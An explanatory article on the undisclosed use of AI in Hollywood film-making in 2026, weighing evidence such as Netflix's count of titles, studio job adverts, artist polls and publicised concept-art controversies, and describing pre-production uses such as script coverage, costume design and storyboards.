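# Undisclosed use of AI in Hollywood film-making, 2026

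## What does it mean to say that Hollywood uses AI quietly?

Undisclosed use of AI in Hollywood is the practice of making films and series with artificial intelligence without telling the public, and sometimes without telling the studio that pays for the work. American magazines were writing about it by mid-2025. In August 2026, The Economist's *Hollywood is entering its AI era* described AI as "quietly" taking on more of the work at all stages, including developing scripts, planning shoots, and generating and editing shots, while well-known film-makers continue to condemn it publicly.

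Hollywood studios have been making deals with AI companies while AI faces public hostility. Kane Parsons, who directed the hit film *Backrooms*, said he would make AI "disappear" if he could. Christopher Nolan, whose new blockbuster adapts *The Odyssey*, described AI as a Trojan Horse. In May Amazon MGM, Amazon's film studio, approved an AI-supported animated series called *Punky Duck*, and two days later the director dropped the project after receiving death threats. Yet in March Netflix paid almost $600m for InterPositive, an AI production company led by the actor and director Ben Affleck. In June Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, invested about $75m in A24, the studio behind *Backrooms*, as part of a partnership to develop AI tools for film.

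The Economist gives three main examples of AI used in the footage itself. Netflix used generative AI to simulate a collapsing building in *The Eternaut*, a 2025 Argentine science-fiction series. *The American Experiment*, a Netflix documentary series, has 17 minutes of AI-enhanced footage, including historical battles. Ted Sarandos, Netflix's co-chief, said the work took half the time and half the money of the alternatives. In *Young Washington*, the director Jon Erwin used AI to add a raging torrent over a 50-foot trench, which spared his actors a risky stunt.

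Netflix and Erwin themselves talked about these uses of AI, so none of them was quiet. On 22 July, eNCA's *A once wary Hollywood slowly warms to AI* (2026), an Agence France-Presse story, had already covered many of the same events, but described Hollywood as weaving the technology into productions "more and more openly" rather than quietly. Both descriptions may be true, since announced and unannounced uses can grow together. But the examples that the two articles share are evidence of open use, so evidence of quiet use has to come from elsewhere.

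The claim in The Economist's report comes from one man, Peter Woodbridge, who says that many studios currently take a "don't ask, don't tell" approach to AI. The phrase was the popular name of an American military policy that let gay people serve as long as they kept silent and their commanders did not ask. In film-making, it means that the studio does not ask how a supplier did the work and the supplier does not say. Woodbridge is a creative technologist who runs DreamLab, a studio of about fifty people in the North West of England. Woodbridge and O'Hare's *Dream Machine* (2026) grew out of his weekly newsletter on AI and creative work. He uses the tools daily and follows the trade closely, though from Britain. His remark is an informed impression, and The Economist's article gives no count, survey or estimate of how much use stays hidden.

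Other reports rest on similar testimony. LAist's *How AI became a Hollywood villain, especially for animators* reports that many people in Hollywood use AI but are reluctant to talk about it. Slashdot's *Hollywood Fights AI In Public While Quietly Building It Into Movies* quotes at length from a Los Angeles Times survey of studio job adverts, in which Yoland Yan, a co-founder of ComfyUI, said that plenty of studios were hiring for AI but "never talk about it in public". Yan's company helps studios manage different AI tools, so he was describing his own market. Semafor's *Hollywood quietly incorporating AI despite public protest* later called Yan "an industry executive" and changed "plenty of studios" to studios in general. These small changes make a supplier's remark read as a judgment on the whole industry.

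The job adverts are stronger evidence. eNCA lists Disney among five traditional studios that have officially stayed out of the AI shift. Yet the adverts suggest that Skywalker Sound, which Disney owns, was recruiting people to build its own AI models for soundtracks and voice transfer, which applies one speaker's tone and pitch to new material. Adverts show what a company intends to do, but they aren't evidence that any particular film used AI.

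### How a film gets made, and by whom

A film begins in development, when a producer or studio takes up an idea, hires a writer and looks for money. Development is the first part of pre-production, which covers everything before shooting, including scripts, budgets, schedules, casting, concept art (pictures of how a place or creature should look) and storyboards (drawings of the film shot by shot). The shoot follows, and is often the shortest stage and the most expensive per day. In post-production, editors cut the footage together, visual effects artists add things the camera could not capture and remove unwanted ones, and sound crews build the soundtrack, including dubbed versions for other countries. The film then goes to cinemas or a streaming service, with trailers and posters to promote it.

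A studio such as Disney or Universal, or a streamer such as Netflix, usually finances a film and distributes it. A production company, such as Erwin's Wonder Project, runs the work from day to day. Vendors, which are outside companies on contract, do parts of the work, especially the effects, and may pass some of it to freelancers. Much of this work happens far from Los Angeles. Visual effects have largely gone to shops around the world, according to Vanity Fair's *The Elephant in the Room* (2025).

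Many people who make films in America belong to unions, which in Hollywood often call themselves guilds. The Writers Guild of America (WGA) represents writers, the Directors Guild of America (DGA) represents directors, and SAG-AFTRA represents actors. Many behind-the-scenes workers belong to a fourth union, IATSE. According to Duke University, IATSE accepts AI as a tool for its members as long as they do not lose jobs because of it. The Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP) bargains with the guilds on behalf of the studios and streamers.

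An artist at an effects house may therefore be two or three contracts away from the executive who approved the film. Audiences learn which software the artist used only if everyone in that chain passes the information on, and anyone in it can fail to do so without meaning to keep a secret.

Film-makers now use AI at every stage of production. PYMNTS's *Lights, Camera, Algorithm as AI Joins the Film Crew* lists concept art, script coverage (a reader's summary and opinion of a screenplay), visual effects and editing. Concept art need not appear on screen, so viewers can't see how it was made. Studios have also begun using AI to soften actors' laugh lines after the shoot, Fast Company Middle East reported, and viewers might not know that the faces on screen have been altered.

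### Generative AI and machine-learning tools

The word "AI" covers two kinds of software that do different things to a film. Generative AI produces new text, images, video or sound from a prompt or an example. For the falling building in *The Eternaut*, for example, Jon Peddie Research observed that the software went beyond assisting the artists and generated the visual content itself.

A machine-learning tool, in the narrow sense, is a program that has learned from examples to do one task. CorridorKey, which a reader mentioned in a comment on Slashdot's story, is one such tool. It cuts actors out of a green-screen background. This is difficult because a single pixel at the edge of someone's hair or on a moving hand can be part actor and part backdrop, and the program has to estimate the proportions before it can remove the green. The result is the actor as filmed, ready to be placed in front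 of another background. The commenter wondered whether this was the "bad" kind of AI or just a faster way to do a boring job.

Hollywood's contracts use a similar boundary. *What the 2023 Hollywood Writers’ Agreement Says About the Use of AI* (2023) reproduces the relevant article of the WGA's agreement, which defines generative AI as AI that learns patterns from data and produces content from them. The article excludes "traditional AI", such as the technologies used for computer-generated imagery and visual effects, and programs for operational and analytical work. The WGA's guide for members, *Artificial Intelligence*, updated in November 2026, still separates the two. But Netflix has since made effects shots with generative models, so you can no longer tell which kind of software produced something just from knowing that it is a visual effect.

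Some AI products both correct existing material and generate new material. The makers of *The Brutalist* used Respeecher, an AI voice program, to make the lead characters' Hungarian sound more authentic. The program generated sound, but it did so to correct performances the actors had given. The Los Angeles Times describes InterPositive's tools as able to fix the lighting of a shot and also to generate a missing shot. Fixing the lighting is close to what a green-screen program does, while generating a shot adds footage that nobody filmed.

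Because the boundary is vague, a production that used a generative model could describe it as "machine learning". That would be true, since generative models are built with machine learning, but it would leave listeners thinking of older effects techniques such as green screens. There may be a good deal of generative work that could be described this way. Lila Shapiro's *Everyone Is Already Using AI (And Hiding It)* (2025), a feature in New York magazine, reported that nearly 100 AI studios were operating in Hollywood. The entrepreneur Bryn Mooser and the actress and writer Natasha Lyonne created one of them, Asteria Film Co.

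Counting every green-screen program as hidden AI is the opposite mistake, and just as easy to make. That count would include a great many films, but it wouldn't show how often studios generate the kind of material that started the dispute with writers and actors.

### Four levels of disclosure

"Quietly" is also too loose a word, because a use of AI can be secret from some people and familiar to others. These uses fall into four levels, according to how widely they are known.

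1. The studio itself does not know. Suppose a freelance artist generates a background overnight and delivers it as hand-painted work. The studio pays for it and puts it in the film, and only the artist knows.
2. Partners know, in confidence. If a company gives a writer material that includes AI-generated text, the WGA's contract obliges the company to tell the writer. That duty does not extend to the audience.
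3. The public knows a total. Netflix has said that it used generative AI on roughly 300 titles, a figure that does not tell a subscriber which ones.
4. The public knows about a named film or series, as with the building in *The Eternaut*.

A level applies to a particular use of AI, not to a whole film. Erwin has described the river in *Young Washington* in detail, but his account doesn't establish what software, if any, helped with the film's budget or sound. A use can also move from one level to another. *The Brutalist* ran into controversy over its Hungarian dialogue after its editor, David Jancso, talked about the voice software in an interview, which made public what the production and its supplier already knew.

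The reasons for silence also differ by level. A studio may keep quiet about its own AI work because it fears audiences or the guilds. An artist who keeps AI use from the studio must have other reasons too, most obviously fear of losing the job or breaking the client's rules. Some silence needs no special explanation, since studios do not usually announce which editing program they used either.

A film may be released without an announcement about AI because the studio told only its partners, because the studio did not know that a vendor had used AI, or because no AI was used. These cases look the same to viewers, so the lack of an announcement is not evidence that a film used AI. Showing that AI was used requires evidence such as a witness, a document, a credit or a visible error.

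### Strikes, reports and contracts, 2023 to 2026

AI became a strike issue in Hollywood in 2023. The writers' contract expired on 2 May that year and the WGA's members voted to strike, according to the Authors Guild (2023). They could return to work from 27 September, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2023). The actors announced their own strike on 13 July and stayed out for 118 days, by SAG-AFTRA's count. Reports of hidden AI use accumulated in 2025. Shapiro's article ran in New York magazine's issue of 2 to 15 June, and on 6 June the critic Sonny Bunch interviewed her for the podcast episode *How the Studios Are (Quietly) Using AI* (2025). In December Vanity Fair described a dinner with the director Timur Bekmambetov at which the guests could agree only that AI was here to stay. In 2026 the writers ratified a new contract on 24 April, which runs from 2 May 2026 to 1 May 2030, according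 to the WGA (2026). The actors approved a four-year deal on 4 June, as Fortune (2026) reported, and The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Actors union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers* (2026) noted that the vote ruled out a repeat of the 2023 strikes. The directors had until 25 June to vote on an agreement that would begin on 1 July, according to the DGA (2026). The Economist's report came out about a month later.

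## How much AI is being used, and how can anyone tell?

The only evidence about AI in Hollywood that covers a large number of productions comes from Netflix. The rest consists of job adverts, polls of artists, remarks by insiders, and accounts of particular films.

### Netflix's count of its own titles

Netflix told investors in its *Q2 26 Shareholder Letter* (2026), dated 16 July, that productions had used "GenAI workflows" on roughly 300 of its titles in 2026, with the largest share of the work in post-production. The figure is probably accurate by Netflix's own method of counting, since the company knows more about its productions than any journalist does and could face legal action for misleading shareholders. However, Netflix did not publish how it counted.

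Netflix's letter does not define a GenAI workflow, although it does define a "view" as the hours watched in the first 91 days after release, divided by the running time. It describes GenAI use at every stage from concept and pre-visualization (rough versions of scenes that help a director plan the shots) to delivery of the finished programme. So a drama for which a designer generated one picture of a castle for a meeting might count the same as *The American Experiment*, which has 17 minutes of AI-enhanced footage.

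Netflix also named only three of the 300 titles: *The American Experiment*, *Glory* from India and *Brasil 70: A Saga do Tri* from Brazil. It makes series and films in more than 50 countries, so without a full list nobody outside the company can say how many of the 300 are Hollywood productions. A "title" could be a film, a whole series or a single season, and perhaps also a production that has not come out yet.

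The period covered by Netflix's figure of about 300 titles is slightly uncertain. The letter gives the year as 2026, which would mean the titles were counted over six and a half months. On the same day's earnings call (Netflix, 2026), Ted Sarandos gave the same figure but said only that titles "now" had used these workflows, which could also mean a running total that includes earlier years.

Converting Netflix's figure to a percentage would require the total number of titles it worked on in the same period, counted in the same way, which Netflix did not give alongside the figure. The share of titles that used generative AI would be half if the total were 600, but a tenth if it were 3,000. The whole Netflix catalogue would be the wrong total to use, because it includes old films and films that Netflix only licensed.

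Netflix's count could be too high or too low. Netflix had a reason to count generously because it was talking to investors who wanted to hear about savings. One analyst asked on the call whether AI might affect its $20 billion content budget. But Netflix attributed the growth to its "creative partners", and its count would leave out any use it didn't know about, such as a background that an effects artist generated without telling anyone.

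Despite these gaps, the letter is better evidence of undisclosed use than anything in The Economist's article, because it comes from the company that commissioned the work. The makers of some of the other titles may have disclosed their use of AI elsewhere, but Netflix named almost none of those titles.

### What the studios are hiring for

No such count exists for the other big studios, but the Los Angeles Times looked for evidence in their job adverts. Its reporters used Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding assistant, to help build a scraper, a program that collects text from web pages automatically. According to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, they gathered openings at Disney, Universal, Paramount, Warner Bros., Sony, Netflix and Amazon MGM. In late June 2026 these companies had about 250 open jobs, of which about 30 were related to AI. Bahamonde (2026), in *La inteligencia artificial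 irrumpe en Hollywood*, puts the number of AI jobs at "almost 30", so the share was about 12% or slightly less.

The newspaper, as quoted by Slashdot, described these jobs as "likely" connected to AI. Someone had to judge this from the text of each advert, and with so few adverts, a few wrong judgments would change the result. If five of the 30 did not belong, the share would drop to 10%. The 30 adverts also average about four per company, too few to say which studio is furthest ahead.

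The Los Angeles Times found that some of the studios advertising these jobs wanted people for creative work, while others wanted them for marketing and analytics. A marketing analyst might use AI to predict which trailer will attract subscribers, but that work doesn't appear in the film. For creative work, Netflix advertised for a "Manager, Generative Workflows", and Semafor noted similar adverts from Disney and Amazon. TechFeed reported that Disney also wanted researchers with doctorates to study computer graphics and AI for Pixar and its other films, although the company was suing AI companies over copyright and had dropped a plan to invest $1 billion in OpenAI.

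Studios were also recruiting people to protect their intellectual property from unauthorized AI use. A lawyer hired for this work could hold a job "connected to AI" even if the studio used none. No advert sought someone to produce AI scripts or AI actors, which matters because writers and actors had gone on strike in 2023 partly because they feared AI would take their jobs.

Hiring is indirect evidence of AI use. A job advert leads to AI footage on screen only if the studio fills the job, the new employee builds or buys a working tool, a production adopts it, and the director keeps the result. Many corporate technology projects fail before they get that far.

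Job adverts can also miss a great deal of AI use. The survey covered seven studios and streamers but not their vendors. Existing employees can start using AI without anybody advertising a job, and Netflix acquired AI specialists by buying InterPositive.

A single count also can't show that AI hiring is growing, although Semafor took the adverts to suggest that the industry was "increasingly" adopting AI. AI jobs in Hollywood are not new. Berger (2023), in *Netflix wants to hire an A.I. ‘Product Manager’ on a $900,000 salary*, reported on one such advert in July 2023, while both the writers and the actors were on strike. If the Los Angeles Times ran its scraper again next June, comparing the two counts would be more useful than the original number alone.

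Job adverts are also odd evidence of secrecy, because the studios posted them on their own websites, where anyone could read them. The adverts show that these companies do not draw attention to their AI work, which is different from hiding it.

### What artists report

Reid Southen, a concept artist who works in film, informally polled professional artists, who are closer to the work than recruiters are. He asked whether anyone had asked them to use AI images as reference or to touch up AI output. About 800 people answered, and nearly half said yes, according to Shapiro's New York magazine article.

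Two kinds of request to artists can hide AI use quite effectively. In one, the artist paints something based on a picture the client generated. In the other, the artist repairs a generated picture, perhaps by fixing a hand with six fingers. Because a human artist delivers the final image in both cases, people who work with it later may not know that AI was used.

But the people who answered the poll chose to do so, which can greatly distort the result. Suppose, to take an invented example, that 10,000 artists saw the poll and clients had asked 1,000 of them to work with AI. Those 1,000 have a grievance, so perhaps 400 of them reply. The other 9,000 have little to report, so perhaps only 400 of them reply as well. Half of the replies would then report such requests, although only one in ten of the artists had received them. This is a real problem for the poll, especially as Southen is a well-known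 critic of AI image generators and artists who share his views were more likely to come across it. The poll could also understate the true figure if artists who had signed non-disclosure agreements (NDAs) kept quiet.

The question was also broad. An artist who got one such request counts the same as an artist who gets them every week. Some who said yes may have refused the request. Professional artists also work for games companies, advertisers and publishers, so some of the requests may not have been for film work.

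In a more recent academic survey, *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace*, Jiang, Taylor and Agnew (2026) found that 85% of 378 professional visual artists never use generative AI in their work. This result and Southen's can both be true, because Southen asked about requests to use AI, and an artist who refused a client's request would answer yes to Southen but still report never using it. Jiang and colleagues also found that artists face pressure to use AI from clients, bosses and peers, as one would expect if Southen's respondents were telling the truth.

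The sample was not specific to film, but even if 85% of film artists avoided generative AI, most large films could still contain at least a little of it, because each film employs many artists. Suppose a production has 20 artists, each with a 15% chance of using generative AI on it. The chance that none of them uses it is 0.85 to the power of 20, or about 4%, so there is a 96% chance that at least one does. These assumptions are crude, because people on the same production influence each other, and somebody who uses AI occasionally may not use it on this particular job.

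Measuring this properly would require asking a random sample of film workers, drawn for instance from union or payroll lists, whether they used a generative model on their last production and whether they told their employer. The sample would need to include staff at foreign effects houses, who do not appear on American union lists. Neither Southen's poll nor the survey by Jiang and colleagues was designed to do this.

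### What insiders have to gain

Without such a survey, the claim that everyone in Hollywood uses AI rests largely on the word of people in the business. Shapiro interviewed both named and anonymous sources. Janice Min, who runs the company behind the Hollywood newsletter The Ankler, and Matthew Belloni, who covers the studios for the news company Puck, have also said that AI use is far more widespread than studios admit. The Los Angeles Times, as quoted by Semafor, called AI Hollywood's "new cosmetic surgery", meaning that everyone knows about it but few people will admit to it.

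Yoland Yan of ComfyUI has the most obvious commercial interest, because nervous studios will find it easier to work with a company like his if AI seems normal. He also hears mainly from people who want to use AI. But his position gives him knowledge that outsiders lack, and he made only a modest remark about hiring. He did not say that every film contained AI.

Min and Belloni sell inside knowledge to people who work in Hollywood, so they benefit from reporting a secret that the whole industry shares, though they don't sell AI tools. They also talk to executives constantly and would lose credibility with well-informed readers if they were badly wrong. A bigger worry is that their testimony may not be independent. Both are former editors of The Hollywood Reporter and know many of the same executives and agents, so they could be repeating what the same person told them.

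The motives of anonymous sources are harder to judge because readers don't know who the sources are. An executive who wants to bring AI into a reluctant studio has a reason to say that all the competitors already use it, and so does a producer who has used it and doesn't want to seem alone. But anonymity also lets people admit things that could lose them work, and these admissions are the most valuable testimony. An artist who says "I used AI on this film and did not tell the client" is reporting their own conduct against their own interest, whereas an executive who says "everybody is doing it" is mostly describing other people, at no personal risk.

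Whether everyone is using AI also depends on what "everyone" and "using" mean. If a screenwriter who asks a chatbot for a list of Norwegian surnames counts, the claim is almost certainly true but of little interest. If "using" means putting generated images on the screen, insiders have given no numbers to support the claim. Their statements are decent evidence that people conceal some use of AI, but poor evidence of how much.

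### Films on the public record

Stephen Follows, who analyses film-industry data, looked for every report of AI actually doing some of the work on a film or show, and counted only those that named the title. He published the results on 1 July in *To what extent is AI being used in movies and TV today?* (Follows, 2026). He covered post-production, from visual effects to voices, dubbing and editing, and checked the claims against more than two dozen productions. He also checked whether makers of AI tools could point to real projects to support their promises.

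Follows concluded that the AI that works in professional film-making is "mostly the boring kind", which saves time on repetitive jobs such as recolouring the characters' eyes in about a thousand shots of *Dune: Part Two*. Much of this work uses machine-learning tools, not generative AI. The most heavily promoted products often did the least. Rumours can overstate the use of AI in films as well as miss it. Follows found that people credit AI with the younger faces in *The Irishman* and *Gemini Man*, which came mainly from traditional computer graphics and a great many artists.

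Follows's method is more reliable than gossip, but it can only find what somebody has disclosed. He says effects companies feel safe talking about boring uses of AI because these replace work that nobody wants, the companies train the tools on their own images and not on other people's art, and the public can roughly picture what the software does. By the same reasoning, companies would be slower to talk about a tool that replaced popular work or learned from other people's art. So the boring uses may dominate the public record partly because disclosing them causes no trouble.

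A list of named films can leave out a lot, as one of Follows's examples shows. MARZ, an effects company in Toronto, says that productions have used its cosmetic tool, Vanity AI, more than 27 times. That figure, for one product from one company, is about as large as his whole set of productions.

Follows also pointed out that only a year earlier a single generated sequence, the collapsing building in *The Eternaut*, had been enough to make headlines. He took this as a sign that things had not gone as far as some people claim. Fifteen days after he published, Netflix announced its 300 titles. That does not prove him wrong, because the two counts use different criteria. Sarandos had described the *Eternaut* sequence as the first generative footage in the finished version of a Netflix original. The 300 titles include any that used generative AI in a workflow, whether or not the result reached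 the screen. Netflix may well have had many of those in 2025 too, so the announcement does not show that use grew 300-fold in a year.

The comparison does show that outsiders can link little of the activity to specific titles. Even if every production Follows examined had been a Netflix title from 2026, which they were not, more than 200 of the 300 would remain unidentified.

### How far the sources agree

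The sources mostly agree on the kind of work AI is used for. Netflix wrote about bigger crowds, battle scenes and establishing shots, the wide views that show where a scene takes place. Follows found software doing tedious repairs, and the Los Angeles Times found no studio advertising for AI writers or actors. Sarandos told investors that AI gives film-makers better tools and that people still make the films. He would be expected to say so, but the job adverts and Follows's examples are consistent with his claim.

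Netflix and McKinsey disagree about where in the process most AI use happens. Netflix puts the largest concentration in post-production. In McKinsey's *Lights, camera, algorithm*, the firm's Alec Wrubel says most of AI's current effect on cost and productivity is in pre-production, where producers use it for storyboards, budgets, script breakdowns (lists of what each scene requires) and shot planning. They differ partly because Netflix was describing the amount of work and Wrubel the benefit from it. McKinsey also sells advice on using AI, so its view is not neutral.

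But Netflix may have a clearer view of post-production. An effects vendor sends a shot to the studio as a file that somebody has to check and approve. A producer who asks a chatbot to estimate the cost of a scene leaves much less of a record. Wrubel says AI is popular in pre-production because its use there does not directly affect the pixels on the screen.

None of these sources gives the share of American films that use generative AI. Most large productions in 2026 probably use it somewhere, if only in a planning document, because so many people work on each one. Generated footage in the finished film is probably much less common. The public evidence for it is a few named titles and an unknown portion of Netflix's 300.

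## Which uses stay out of sight before shooting begins?

Almost nothing that people make in pre-production appears in the film. A script summary goes to an executive and a storyboard to the camera crew, and neither is much use once the scene has been shot. Viewers would not see this work anyway, so nobody has to hide the use of AI in it from them. Hiding it from colleagues and employers is harder, because some of them handle the results.

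| Work | What the tool takes in | What it returns | Who used to do it | Who would know at a minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Script coverage | A screenplay | A summary and an opinion | Assistants and paid readers | Whoever ran the script through the tool |
| Drafting with a chatbot | A prompt, outline or earlier draft | Dialogue, scenes, notes | Writers and development staff | The person typing |
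| Budgets and schedules | A script, pay rates, dates | A list of needs, a cost estimate, a shooting order | Line producers (who manage a film's spending) and assistant directors | The production office |
| Pitch images | A description of a character or world | Polished still pictures | Freelance artists, or nobody | The person pitching |
| Mood boards (collages that set a film's look) | A description of light, colour or period | Pictures in a matching style | Designers, using photographs and film stills | The designer |
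| Concept art | A prompt, sketch or photograph | Designs for costumes, creatures and places | Concept artists and illustrators | The artist, or whoever supplied the reference picture |
| Storyboards | A scene or a rough sketch | A picture for each shot | Storyboard artists and some directors | The director |
| Moving previews | A storyboard picture and a description of the movement | A clip of a few seconds | Animators working with 3D models | The director and the effects supervisor |

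### Script coverage, drafts and budgets

Assistants write much of Hollywood's script coverage, often at weekends and from stacks of scripts they will never finish, according to 34th Street Magazine's *Before the Movies Begin, AI is Already Watching* (2026). A producer whose small company uses AI to cover about ten scripts a week estimated in The Ankler that it saves about three hours per script. At that rate, the company would save around 1,500 hours a year, or roughly three-quarters of a full-time job, though the real saving depends on how long people spend checking the summaries.

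Executives may have trouble recognising AI-written coverage. A language model can get a plot wrong, for instance by blaming a murder on the wrong character, but an executive would have to read the script to notice, and coverage exists to spare executives from doing that. Screenwriters usually don't see the coverage, so a writer whose script is turned down can't tell whether a person read it.

That matters to writers because a reader can recommend a script as well as grade it. The writer Van Robichaux recalled in TheWrap's *Could AI Kill Off Hollywood's Talent Pipeline?* that he got his agent because an assistant liked one of his scripts and told the right person. The assistant later became a producer on *The Brutalist*.

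Companies mostly seem to know about this kind of AI use, and some ask for it. In *How Hollywood support staff are integrating AI into workflows*, an article for The Hollywood Reporter, Galuppo described support staff using AI for everything from mundane tasks to creative development while their employers cut costs. An unnamed studio assistant told her that being urged to use AI raised an obvious question: "Are you asking me to teach you how to replace me with technology?" LAist's *AI worries are spreading throughout Hollywood* reported that executives and financiers, as well as assistants, fear a "Moneyball Era" in which analytics outweigh their judgment about scripts.

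An assistant could also use a chatbot without permission to get through the weekend's scripts. Employers would have good reason to object, since pasting an unreleased screenplay into a public chatbot puts a copy on another company's servers. Nobody has published figures on how often this happens.

AI use in drafting is even harder to detect. A chatbot returns ordinary text, which the writer can revise until little of the original wording is left. The WGA's disclosure rule covers what companies give to writers, but a writer who asks a chatbot at home for ten ways to end a scene may be the only person who knows. Galuppo's report that AI has reached creative development makes such use more plausible, but it doesn't connect a chatbot to any particular screenplay.

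AI use in budgeting and scheduling can easily stay out of sight because studios rarely publish a film's detailed budget, let alone name the software behind it. *AI at the Studios* (Barmack, 2024) already discussed AI in casting and budgeting from a working producer's point of view. A bad AI estimate would also look much like a bad human one. If a program failed to account for the limited hours child actors can work, the production would discover the mistake when it ran out of shooting days, and outsiders would hear only that the film had gone over budget.

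### Pitch images, mood boards and concept art

Executives want to see a character or a world before they approve an animated film or series, so pitches rely heavily on pictures. Ashley Cullins, who writes about Hollywood deals for The Ankler, told LAist that using AI to try out character designs "helps you get to proof of concept faster". A writer who can't draw can now take twenty AI images to a meeting. Before, that writer might have paid an artist for two or three pictures, or borrowed stills from other people's films, so it is hard to say how much paid work the AI images replace. It is also hard to say for mood boards, which designers have always assembled largely from other people's pictures.

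Concept art is different because people draw it for a living. Alex Hirsch, who created the Disney series *Gravity Falls*, told LAist that he knew of animation studios that had fired visual development artists, who design a production's characters and settings. According to Hirsch, the studios found that they could get far more pictures from the image generator Midjourney and keep one or two artists to choose among them. Hirsch knows the animation business well and spoke on the record, but he strongly opposes AI art and was describing other people's decisions at studios he did not name.

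### One costume, from prompt to wardrobe

AI can also shape a design when a person draws the version the studio receives. New York magazine's 2025 feature on hidden AI use described a costume designer who generates images with AI and then hires an illustrator to redraw them. The steps below add details to that account based on how a costume job usually runs.

1. The designer types a description of the character into an image generator, perhaps adding photographs of period clothes, and gets back dozens of costumes. If the designer uses a studio account, the studio may have a record of the prompts. If it is a personal account, the studio has nothing to look at.
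2. The designer picks one picture and sends it to an illustrator to redraw. The illustrator may learn that it came from AI, or guess from a belt that melts into a coat. Costume illustrators and designers in Hollywood share a union, the Costume Designers Guild, so the guild could hear about it from a member. But that member would be reporting someone who gives them work.
3. The illustrator redraws the costume, fixing whatever a tailor could not sew. The file now contains real brush strokes, and the invoice is for real hours of drawing. A studio that checked the file for signs of AI would find none.
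4. The designer shows the drawing to the director and the studio. Asking who drew it would not reveal the AI use, because the truthful answer is the illustrator. Asking where the idea came from might, if the designer answered honestly.
5. A workshop makes the costume and an actor wears it. Viewers see real cloth on a real person. Even if the drawing later appears in a book, it shows an illustrator's work.

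So the illustrator is the person most likely to expose the AI use. Reid Southen's poll of artists suggests that many of them have seen such use.

Designers may hire illustrators without meaning to hide their use of AI. They have long given illustrators rough sketches and magazine cuttings to work from, and designers who draw badly might hire an illustrator whether or not they had used AI. The arrangement becomes deceptive if the designer lets the studio believe that no AI was involved. The illustrator still gets a job, but may lose the days of work once spent trying out ideas before the final drawing. A guild might notice its members billing fewer days, but it couldn't tell from the bills whether AI was the cause.

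### When concept art comes out

Studios have made concept art easier to inspect by publishing it. As Creative Bloq's *The Masters of the Universe AI art controversy* (2026) observed, art that once went unpublished now appears in artists' portfolios, making-of videos and books for fans. In August 2026, fans voiced suspicions of AI use in three superhero and fantasy films because of such material.

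The strongest case is *Masters of the Universe*, because the vendor confirmed it. When someone on Instagram asked Chromatic Studio whether it had used AI for its sketches of King Randor's costume, the company replied that it uses AI as a tool "when it speeds production up" and added, "The design work is ours." It did not specify how much of the sketches AI made. One commenter alleged that an artist had painted over AI output, which would resemble the costume example above, but this is unconfirmed.

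The evidence about *Spider-Man: Brand New Day* is much weaker, since it concerns one picture of a New York street in an art book with hundreds of pictures. Wilding (2026), in *Spider-Man: Brand New Day Under Fire For Alleged AI Usage In Concept Art*, listed what fans had spotted: part of a taxi in the middle of the road, a shop sign reading "DEII" instead of "DELI", and fire escape steps that run into each other. Image generators make mistakes like these, but the book's publisher blamed a cloning tool and photobashing, according to Comic Basics' *'Spider-Man: Brand New Day' Art Book AI Backlash Gets a Response* (2026). A cloning tool copies one part of a picture over another, and photobashing means building a picture from pieces of photographs. Either could leave part of a taxi in the road, and cloning a patch of blank sign over the foot of an L would turn it into an I.

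Other people suggested that Photoshop's automatic fill had caused the errors. That tool is more than 15 years old and covers a gap using nearby parts of the picture. But blaming Photoshop no longer rules out generative AI, because its maker, Adobe, now builds AI image generation into its products. The publisher's explanation is more useful because it names particular techniques. An early version of the file with its layers intact could probably settle the matter.

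An anonymous Reddit user called StingRe, who claimed to have designed the book's layout, gave an account that may matter more than the taxi. Gizmodo's *'Spider-Man: Brand New Day' Is Caught In a Tangled AI Web* reported the comments, some of which have since disappeared. StingRe said they knew of no AI art in the book but had heard that freelancers used AI to fill in backgrounds. They said any art flagged for AI either never reached them or was removed from the book. StingRe also wrote that contracts required artists to deliver wholly original work, so anyone who took a shortcut did so by choice and not on the company's orders.

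Nobody has verified StingRe's identity, and the part about freelancers is second-hand. Somebody who worked on the book would also have a reason to defend it. If the account is true, some artists used AI against their client's rules, the client caught at least some of them, and the public heard about it only because of an argument over a taxi. The published book would also be a poor guide to how much AI the artists used, because the most obvious examples were already gone.

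A promotional video for the third film, *Supergirl*, showed designs for the character Lobo that Dark Horizons thought looked AI-generated (*"Supergirl" Lobo Featurette Gets Pulled*). The video then came down, which made people more suspicious. But Comics Beat cautioned that the art might not be AI-generated, and nobody involved with the film had commented. The removal is weak evidence of AI use, because a studio might pull a video to stop an argument whether or not the accusation was true.

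Creative Bloq suggested that studios that insist on using AI may have to stop publicizing their preparatory work. Outsiders would then lose one of their few ways of seeing that work.

### Storyboards and moving previews

A set of storyboards is harder to generate than a single costume. A character has to look the same in every picture, the furniture has to stay put when the camera turns, and someone who leaves one shot walking to the right should usually enter the next from the left. An AI tool can draw each picture attractively and still produce a sequence that nobody could film. Joel Kuwahara, a co-founder of the animation company Bento Box, tested AI storyboarding, but the test failed.

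The best-known evidence since then comes from Martin Scorsese, who in June 2026 became an adviser to Black Forest Labs, a German company of about 70 people that makes image generators. He uses its technology only for storyboards, according to *Martin Scorsese becomes the latest — and most unlikely — Hollywood voice for AI* (2026). He has drawn his own storyboards for 70 years and said the tool gets his ideas across to cinematographers and production designers much faster. Consequence reported that the company also posted a video of him working with FLUX, its image model. Faber (2026), in *What Does AI Creep Mean for Hollywood?*, quoted him calling the process "creatively freeing".

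This shows that a demanding director finds the pictures useful, but it doesn't fairly test whether storyboard tools have overcome the problems Kuwahara met. Scorsese advises the company, and the company chose what to put in its video. His task is also easier for the software, because he already knows what the shot should be and will be there to explain it, so a picture with a mistake can still be useful. In animation, other artists later build the characters' movements and expressions from the storyboards, often without the director in the room, so mistakes cause more trouble. A better test would be to give the same scenes to a storyboard artist and an AI tool, then count how many of each one's pictures the production had to redraw.

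Other evidence from people in the business points to speed. The director Eliza McNitt said at an industry conference that AI tools help her communicate more clearly with her crew (Loving, 2026, *AI Filmmakers Say Humans Need to Be Involved in Productions*). Sam Tung, a storyboard artist who helps negotiate for the Animation Guild, told LAist that image generators are no better than he and his colleagues are, but "certainly faster", and that they look cheaper for now. His admission is persuasive because it goes against his interests. LAist reported that a producer who cares mostly about speed could replace a team of storyboard artists with one person who sorts through a tool's output. The remaining artist and the director would know, but viewers couldn't tell from the finished film.

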